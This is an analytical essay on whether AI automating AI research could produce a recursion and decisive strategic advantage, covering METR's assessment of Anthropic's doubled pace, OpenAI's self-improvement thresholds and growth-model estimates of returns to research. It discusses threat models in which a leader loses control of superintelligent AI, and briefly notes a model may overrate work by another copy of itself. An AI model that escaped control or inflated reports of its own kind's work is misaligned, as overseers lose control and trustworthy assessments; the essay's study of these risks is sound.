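Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that the only country with superintelligence could overpower its rivals as completely as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro then conquered the Inca empire with an even smaller force, which makes it hard to attribute Cortés's victory to luck.

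But the Spaniards had major advantages besides steel and gunpowder. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, including many of its leaders. Tens of thousands of local allies, above all from the rival state of Tlaxcala, fought alongside Cortés. The Spaniards also took the Aztec and Inca rulers hostage. The conquests show how quickly an empire can fall to a small force, but it is hard to say how much technology contributed.

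Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the discussion of KatjaGrace's guide that local help doesn't spoil the comparison, because an AI that wanted power could also exploit a conflict between human factions and end up in charge. A state with superintelligence could do the same, and would presumably be good at finding allies. His point about allies is fair, but it doesn't apply to smallpox, which the Spaniards brought by accident.

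The Aztecs also had almost no warning, whereas modern governments can read about superintelligence years in advance, spy on the companies trying to build it, and prepare. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* argues that an advantage is decisive only relative to the opponents one faces, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so now.

### The argument as five premises

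The case for treating recursion as a unique prize has five premises:

1. AI systems can take over AI research.
2. This produces superintelligence, or at least a large lead over rivals.
3. The gain reaches all technologies, and not only AI.
4. The leader can turn the gain into dominance before its rivals catch up.
5. The leader keeps control of the AI.

Amadori and colleagues find a very similar chain behind what they call the "dominance doctrine". One of the doctrine's best-known advocates is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who claims in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of only months could be decisive. Amadori and colleagues say a central assumption of the doctrine is that people will be able to control superintelligence.

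Others accept different parts of the chain. Those who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but expect humans to lose control of it. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work and speed up science, but not to produce weapons that let one country prevail over all the others. Someone could accept that AI will take over AI research and still hold this view, because the dispute is about what a country could do with the results.

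A chain of premises is weaker than any of its links. If each of the five has an 80% chance of being true and they are all independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. Someone could find every premise likely and still think the conclusion probably false.

However, the premises are not independent. If each generation of AI makes the next one much easier to build, superintelligence is more likely, and the leader has a better chance of achieving dominance before anyone catches up. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each premise has a 95% chance of being true if progress is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each premise still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true rises to about 44%.

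Fast progress, however, probably makes the leader less likely to keep control, because people have less time to check what the AI systems are doing. If the leader has a 65% chance of keeping control when progress is fast and a 95% chance when it is slow, and the probabilities of the other four premises stay the same, the chance that all five are true falls back to about 35%.

That is almost the same answer as the simple multiplication gave, but the chance that the leader would build something powerful enough for dominance and then lose control of it has risen from about 8%, with independent premises, to about 15%. These numbers are made up, but in general, if the conditions that make the prize larger also make it harder to control, a government that looks only at the overall chance of success will underestimate the chance of disaster.

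Multiplying probabilities can also make an argument look weaker than it is. A state might gain a large advantage even if one premise failed, for example if humans still did a tenth of the research. And a government doesn't need to think success is likely before it tries, because a one-in-three chance of dominating the world, or of a rival doing so, would worry any defence ministry. President Trump's AI Action Plan already describes AI development as a "race to achieve global dominance", according to pimpale.

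### A recursion that never explodes

A more modest version of the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. A recursion might double the pace of progress, never accelerate further, and still leave rivals behind. Kokotajlo defended a similar view in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

Suppose two countries are level, and one starts a recursion that doubles the speed of its software progress. After a year, it has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and its rival has made one. If the rival then starts an equally fast recursion, it stays six months behind, because both countries now make a year's worth of progress at the old pace every six months. KatjaGrace reports from Bostrom's book that leading technological projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, so a six-month lead would be fairly ordinary.

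Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. With an extra year of software progress, the leader could therefore match its rival's AI with a third of the chips, or run three times as many copies on the same number. That would be very useful for finding flaws in enemy software or designing better drones, but a rival with three times as many chips could make up the difference.

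A six-month lead would matter much more if it came just as AI was becoming able to do something entirely new, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses that a rival could not detect. Otherwise, this version of recursion offers something closer to Britain's industrial lead than to a strategic monopoly. Governments might still race for it, since each would rather be ahead than behind.

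## How much of AI development AI already does

AI can help a laboratory double its pace of progress without a recursion, and the laboratory's research might still stop entirely without people. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, may have doubled its pace by October 2026 while people still ran its research. The first of the five premises, that AI systems can take over AI research, therefore raises two separate questions: how much AI speeds research up, and how much research AI can do without people.

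### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

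The evaluators had access to far more than outsiders normally see. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of the material, which includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

Anthropic's staff use unreleased models for research before the public can, so tracking only the public models would miss the latest part of the trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026.

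METR's main measurement uses an index of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and it stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it can still compare models from different years. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

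METR's overall conclusion, quoted by thezvi, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because METR also allows for the chance that the index is misleading.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. If the pace has risen by only 30%, AI's contribution is about a quarter of the old pace. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks that other causes played a large part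 in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The result contradicted METR's expectations. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in compute. Evaluators who start out sceptical can still be wrong, but wishful thinking is less likely to have led them to see a doubling in ambiguous data.

On the second question, however, METR reported that Anthropic's researchers said AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them and makes few important contributions entirely by itself, although METR saw some signs that this would change soon. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and said that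 many of METR's conclusions matched his. So although AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026, the company was not running an intelligence recursion.

### How far to trust the doubling

Outsiders can't check most of METR's case. METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its rivals go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to achieve it.

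thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence does. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit it together. Full publication might therefore leave experts disagreeing about the size of the acceleration.

The published estimate also depends on how one analyses the scores, and at the low end the acceleration would be negligible. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

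Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. First, Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, making the later rise look steeper than it was. This would explain the whole gap only if Anthropic's earlier pace was about 36% faster than its scores suggest. Second, rival developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores less reliable than Anthropic's and 1.9 the better estimate.

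Anthropic may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. If it was behind its competitors and then caught up, some of the doubling would be a return to normal speed. The recent progress would still be real, but it would be a poor reason to expect every other company to double its pace too.

The estimate has also risen as newer models have been included. The technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. thezvi thinks these models rule out the more modest explanation that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old rate. The public models alone are consistent with that explanation, but with the unreleased models included, scores keep rising at the faster rate after the jump. However, there are only three unreleased models, and their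 scores are available only to Anthropic and the people it gives access to.

The index also consists mostly of tasks whose answers a computer can check, the kind developers can train models on by trial and feedback. A model can therefore improve quickly on the index but more slowly at work with no agreed right answer, such as choosing which experiments to run. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because some growth rates have recently risen again and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

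### Why the staff say twelve and the index says two

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, that is double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents gave them little thought, and a gain for one employee is not the same as a gain for the company. A programmer who finishes a week's coding in half a day may then wait several days for chips to run the experiment, and several more for a colleague to decide what to do with the result.

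People also do different kinds of work when AI makes some tasks quick. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work and distinguished how much faster they finished their tasks from how much more valuable their work became. Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent for twenty extra charts, which take ten minutes instead of the two days they would have taken by hand. The researcher now makes charts much faster, but would never have drawn most of these without AI because they weren't worth two days of work.

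METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey's problems included its sample size and the framing of its questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, even though coding is only part of the job.

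A textbook formula shows how an inference like this works. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, and coding has a weight of one third. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, research output rises by a factor of

8^(1/3) = 2.

The factor is about 2.8 if coding has a weight of one half, and about 1.5 if it has a weight of one fifth. It also depends on whether the new code is as good as the old. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and a weight of one third gives a factor of about 1.6.

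Kwa assumes that the new code matches the old in quality and verbosity, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. His estimate is also about individual researchers' output, and the pace of the whole company could rise by less because experiments need compute as well as people.

### What Anthropic concluded for itself

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied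 a 1.97-fold speedup.

An estimate of 1.97 is technically consistent with "not yet by a factor of 2", but all these numbers are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

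A company that judges its own progress against a threshold it set has an incentive to conclude that it is just below that threshold. That doesn't mean Anthropic was dishonest, and it gave METR the private figures that made the criticism possible. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". It put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, so "leads" is a strong word for it. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and a model may well overrate work done by another copy of itself.

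Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it can't by itself explain a doubling in the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from AI's help with the work that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the 26% itself. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But Anthropic presumably gave Claude the easiest work first. Extrapolating from the first quarter of the work means assuming that the last quarter, which includes choosing research directions, will be about as easy to automate.

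### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is for AI that can improve itself recursively, which the company equates with fully automated AI research. A model reaches it if it is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or if it brings about a new generation of models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

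High is therefore a threshold for assistance, and a model can reach it without completing a research project alone. There are two routes to Critical. The first requires an AI that does the research itself. The second is the fivefold speed-up, which a laboratory could in principle achieve with people still in charge if its AI systems were good enough assistants. That would count as Critical under OpenAI's framework but would not meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of a recursion.

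In November 2026, OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model High for self-improvement. METR's estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic gives a sense of how far that is from OpenAI's Critical threshold, although the companies and starting dates differ. A laboratory that needed twenty weeks for a generation of models in 2024 would need ten at twice the pace, but would have to do it in four to meet the threshold.

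### What agents manage by themselves

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) directly tested whether AI agents can do research independently. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, were given research questions from two papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have remembered the answers from their training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

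Two papers are a small sample, and an author may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Anthropic has also trained several stronger models since then. But Anthropic's researchers describe a similar pattern, in which AI can build and run an experiment, while people are still better at choosing the experiment and deciding whether it shows anything.

OpenAI's records of its own work support the same conclusion. In September 2026, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Yet Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. Such tasks can still save that person most of a day, so they are evidence that AI speeds up research,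 but not that it could develop its own successors without human help.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measure of how well AI works independently is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

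METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. After METR updated its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work (about 170 hours) in a little over a year at the faster rate and in more than two years at the slower one.

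However, the recent measurements are very noisy. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its upper limit. Lee concludes that the acceleration on this chart might be a statistical artefact. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so they can't confirm or refute the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic.

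The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score every one of them, that none involves other people or agents, and that few penalise mistakes or the waste of scarce resources. AI researchers have to work with others, judge results that a computer can't score, and avoid mistakes and waste, especially when their laboratory has limited chips. The 50% standard is also lenient, and the horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. An agent that fails half the time is useful to someone who can spot the failures, but in an autonomous laboratory other AI systems would have to spot them.

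Data from real work do suggest slower growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures OpenAI released on how its own staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart or in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years.

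Naam's findings and METR's assessment of Anthropic could both be right, though they cover some of the same months and seem to conflict. METR measured how quickly models improve on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, while Naam looked at how long models can work on messy tasks at OpenAI. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. If both findings hold, AI can make researchers much faster without getting much closer to replacing them.

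### Where researchers disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger (March 2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees mostly expected AI to go from assisting with research to developing AI autonomously, but disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

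Company researchers see unreleased models and internal results, so they may know more. They also chose to work at companies whose value depends on AI progress, which may make them more inclined to expect it. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured, so they can't show whether that evidence would have changed anyone's mind.

Unless METR has badly misread evidence that few others can see, sceptics must now accept that AI markedly speeds up research at one leading company. But the same assessment found that people still make the most important contributions, and no company has shown that its AI systems can design a successor without human help. The first premise remains a forecast, although a government would be unwise to assume it will have years of warning before it comes true.

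## Whether each improvement would speed up the next

If AI systems take over AI research, progress will keep speeding up only if each generation's gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of the next improvement. The second premise, that a recursion would produce superintelligence or at least a large lead, depends heavily on how the two compare.

A company can speed up once and then go no faster, so Anthropic's doubled pace doesn't show whether each improvement would speed up the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a mathematical model to show that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that self-amplifying progress can look ordinary at first. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the two effects separately, using a model that economists built for another purpose.

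### The standard growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how technology improves across a whole economy. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, applied it to AI research. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, it is a single equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and the left-hand side is the speed at which A increases. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) measures A by how little compute the software needs to reach a given level of performance. If 2025 software matches the performance of 2024 software with a third of the compute, its A is three times as high.

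Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, a problem known as "stepping on toes". If λ is one half, doubling the number of researchers multiplies growth by only about 1.4.

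The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time A doubles, unless the research workforce expands. A team of fixed size that doubled the quality of its software in one year would then need two years for the next doubling and four years for the one after that.

There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) showed that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development need more and more research to keep progressing at the same rate. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping that up took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

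Chip research still produced large gains. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over that period, while the 18-fold increase in researchers amounts to a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with nearly five doublings of output. This ratio is the returns to research effort, or r. In the model it equals λ/β, because steady growth requires the gain from extra researchers to exactly offset the growing difficulty of the work.

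So ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1. The value of r for chips isn't a forecast for AI, however. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people. In a software-only recursion, labour grows but the stock of chips does not, so r is lower.

### What changes when the researchers are software

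In Jones's economy the researchers are people, and a better chip doesn't produce more of them. Over a much longer period, better technology did lead to more people. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years, the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and the technology that came from those ideas fed more people. The loop weakened in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children.

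If AI does all the research, a loop of this kind could run much faster. Better software can add to the workforce by letting the same chips run more copies of the AI or by making each AI system more capable. In the first case, doubling the efficiency doubles the number of researchers. In the second, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling A is also equivalent to doubling the workforce, though they admit this is questionable.

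In both cases E grows in proportion to A, so A can take its place in the equation. Apart from a constant, this gives

growth rate of A = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

Every doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is 1 and β is one half, so that r is 2, each doubling makes progress about 41% faster. If λ is one half and β is 1, so that r is one half, each doubling makes progress about 29% slower. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

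When r is below 1, the AI still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is above 1, progress accelerates, but Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually as AI approaches the limits of physics and computation. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The equation also assumes that people contribute nothing. As long as people still do part of the work, the effective workforce grows more slowly than A, so the threshold is harder to reach. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's productivity gains have not yet been large enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

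### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) and language models. They measured growth in each subfield's research effort by counting published papers. They measured the resulting progress using existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen.

Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold, but the uncertainty is very large. Language models have the highest central estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both extend below 1. Taken at face value, these estimates make an explosion quite plausible, but a fizzle is hard to rule out.

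Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. Language models pass signals through their layers using "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision research. A count of papers about language omits that research. Ho and Whitfill could have included all computer vision papers, but many of those are unrelated to language models.

They therefore tried a second method, which uses figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's annual spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds, since that is roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending. In logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into a steady rate, the growth in output divided by the weighted growth in inputs is

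1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This result is just below the threshold, though the same post also gives central estimates above it. The intervals are wide enough that the two methods' results are consistent, but the choice of method affects the estimate as much as anything in the data. Neither result accounts for limits on compute for experiments, which Ho and Whitfill think could bring every estimate below 1.

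### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues work out how fast progress would accelerate if the paper-based estimates were right. They average the central values across the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by

2^0.39 ≈ 1.31

and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software currently takes to halve the compute needed for training. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. By the ninth, a doubling takes about two weeks. The total time for all nine is

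4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The software is then 512 times as good as at the start, and progress is slightly more than ten times as fast. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes near the end. After ten and a half months, three doublings have passed, but the pace has only a little more than doubled. A rival looking at the laboratory then might reasonably conclude that it was doing well but not exploding, even though it would reach the tenfold pace in less than seven months.

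In this example, Chan and colleagues cautiously assume that the first doubling takes as long as it does now, even though millions of AI researchers have replaced a few thousand people at the laboratory. But their other assumptions are generous, since they hold r at 1.39 throughout and assume that nothing else slows progress.

### Why a λ of 1.40 is suspicious

An average λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by about 2.6, while the usual assumption is that the rate at most doubles. Some increasing returns are possible, since researchers learn from one another and a larger field can support more specialists, but the estimate implies that these benefits greatly outweigh duplication and waiting. Ho and Whitfill themselves call an exponent above 1 unrealistic.

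Ho and Whitfill explain that they can't estimate the two exponents, λ and β, separately from the data because they have only an average rate of progress for each subfield. If research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, the ratio of those rates gives λ/β, but many pairs of λ and β have the same ratio. They hope that the ratio is still reasonably reliable.

The table shows how much depends on this. Each row starts from the same first doubling of 4.5 months.

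| Assumed values | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| λ = 1, β = 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 21 months |
| λ = 1, β = 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% | 42 months |
| λ = 0.5, β = 1.01 | 0.50 | 142% | 20 years |

If λ falls to 1 and β stays the same, r is about 0.99 and there is no explosion. Nine doublings would take three and a half years, almost exactly as long as at a constant pace. This is a sensitivity check, not a new estimate, because refitting the model to the data with λ fixed at 1 would probably lower β too.

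The second row shows what happens if the ratio is right and only the individual exponents are wrong. Progress still accelerates, but reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. The high λ therefore doesn't refute Chan and colleagues' argument as long as the ratio is right, but it does mean that the 17-month figure deserves very little weight.

### Errors in both directions

The data come from a period when developers used far more compute each year, which may have made software research look more productive than it was. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which is much better than earlier designs with a lot of compute but only slightly better with a little. Someone who measures its benefit at today's scale will credit researchers with a gain that also required more compute.

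Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the same problem in terms of low-hanging fruit. Whenever the hardware grew, researchers could look for algorithms that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had looked before. If AI develops its successors on a fixed stock of chips, there is no new scale to provide more easy ideas.

An error of this kind wouldn't have to be very large to change the answer. A value of 1.39 for r would fall below 1 if slightly more than a quarter of the measured software progress depended on growing compute, and nobody has a good estimate of the true share.

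Other omissions suggest that the estimates of r are too low. Most cover only the first training run, leaving out later training and improvements to the programs that give a model its instructions and tools. The estimates of progress may also be out of date. Some recent figures suggest that models become six times as efficient each year, rather than three. At that rate, Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI would give an r of about 1.6 instead of 0.96. Chan and colleagues' example already uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, which implies slightly more than sixfold growth a year.

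The OpenAI figures also leave out academic research, which the company draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academia's staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies'. If so, including academia would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r, because the same progress would have come from a smaller increase in effort.

Because laboratories use one another's ideas, progress in the field as a whole could amplify itself even if no single laboratory's progress could do so alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models this with the reproduction number, which is above 1 when improvements lead to larger further improvements. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 alone, and each gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, their combined number is 1.1. Someone who measured either laboratory in isolation would wrongly conclude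 that its gains would fade.

A deeper problem is that A measures efficiency, while an intelligence explosion is supposed to involve intelligence. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that struggled to stay on topic for a page, would arguably have little effect on the world. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, a gain in capability matters more than the model allows, and r is too low. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring it instead could also lower r.

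Even for efficiency, existing estimates of r are based on how much compute it takes to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute it takes to run one. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether research improves training and running efficiency equally.

With errors this large on both sides, I would treat an r above 1 as a serious possibility and not as a finding.

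### A million researchers and a tenfold speed-up

The immediate speed-up from replacing a laboratory's staff with AI depends on λ, while r determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. Suppose a company replaces a thousand human researchers with a million equally good AI researchers. Research labour rises a thousandfold, and the growth rate rises by a factor of 1000^λ.

If λ is 1, progress becomes a thousand times as fast. If λ is one half, it becomes about 32 times as fast, and if λ is one third, it becomes

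1000^(1/3) = 10

times as fast. This happens to match the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues suppose for their million researchers, so their figure already allows for an enormous amount of duplicated and wasted effort.

A λ of 1.40, however, leads to the absurd result that progress would be about 16,000 times as fast and the first doubling would take twelve minutes instead of four and a half months. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments and some discoveries have to come before others.

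Jones designed the model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, so nobody has tested it on a thousandfold jump. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of the software limits how much progress extra researchers can add at any one time. His version handles the problem of infinite Radfords better, but Ho and Whitfill say it is harder to estimate.

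Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading AI companies about the same 900-fold increase in research labour that Davidson and Houlden imagine. The researchers expected that limited compute for experiments would probably hold back progress, which is one reason to doubt that λ stays near 1 over such a large increase.

The initial jump could matter a great deal even if the gains then faded. Suppose λ is one third and β is 1.01, so that r is only 0.33. The laboratory begins at ten times the old pace and completes its first doubling in about two weeks. Each later doubling takes 60% longer than the one before. After seven months, the laboratory has completed five doublings, and the next will take slightly longer than doublings do today.

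At the old pace, five doublings would have taken more than 22 months, so this laboratory is now about 15 months ahead of a rival that started level with it and never sped up. It gained this lead without an explosion and with r far below 1.

### Generation time

In the growth model, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, it takes time to turn an improvement into better research, because someone has to design, train and deploy a new system. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the length of this cycle the generation time. His August 2026 paper shows that it largely determines how explosive an intelligence explosion can be.

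When r is above 1, the standard model strangely implies that software would become infinitely good in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only about 19 months in total. The software would become infinitely good less than two months after progress reached ten times today's pace.

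As far as Ord knows, nobody in the field expects a literal singularity. He treats one in a model as a sign that the model must stop matching reality at some earlier date. Genewein and colleagues likewise call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, since frictions in finite systems usually bend such curves into an S-shape long before they reach infinity. But whether a model tends towards a singularity still matters, because it affects how wild the predictions are in the period before the model breaks down.

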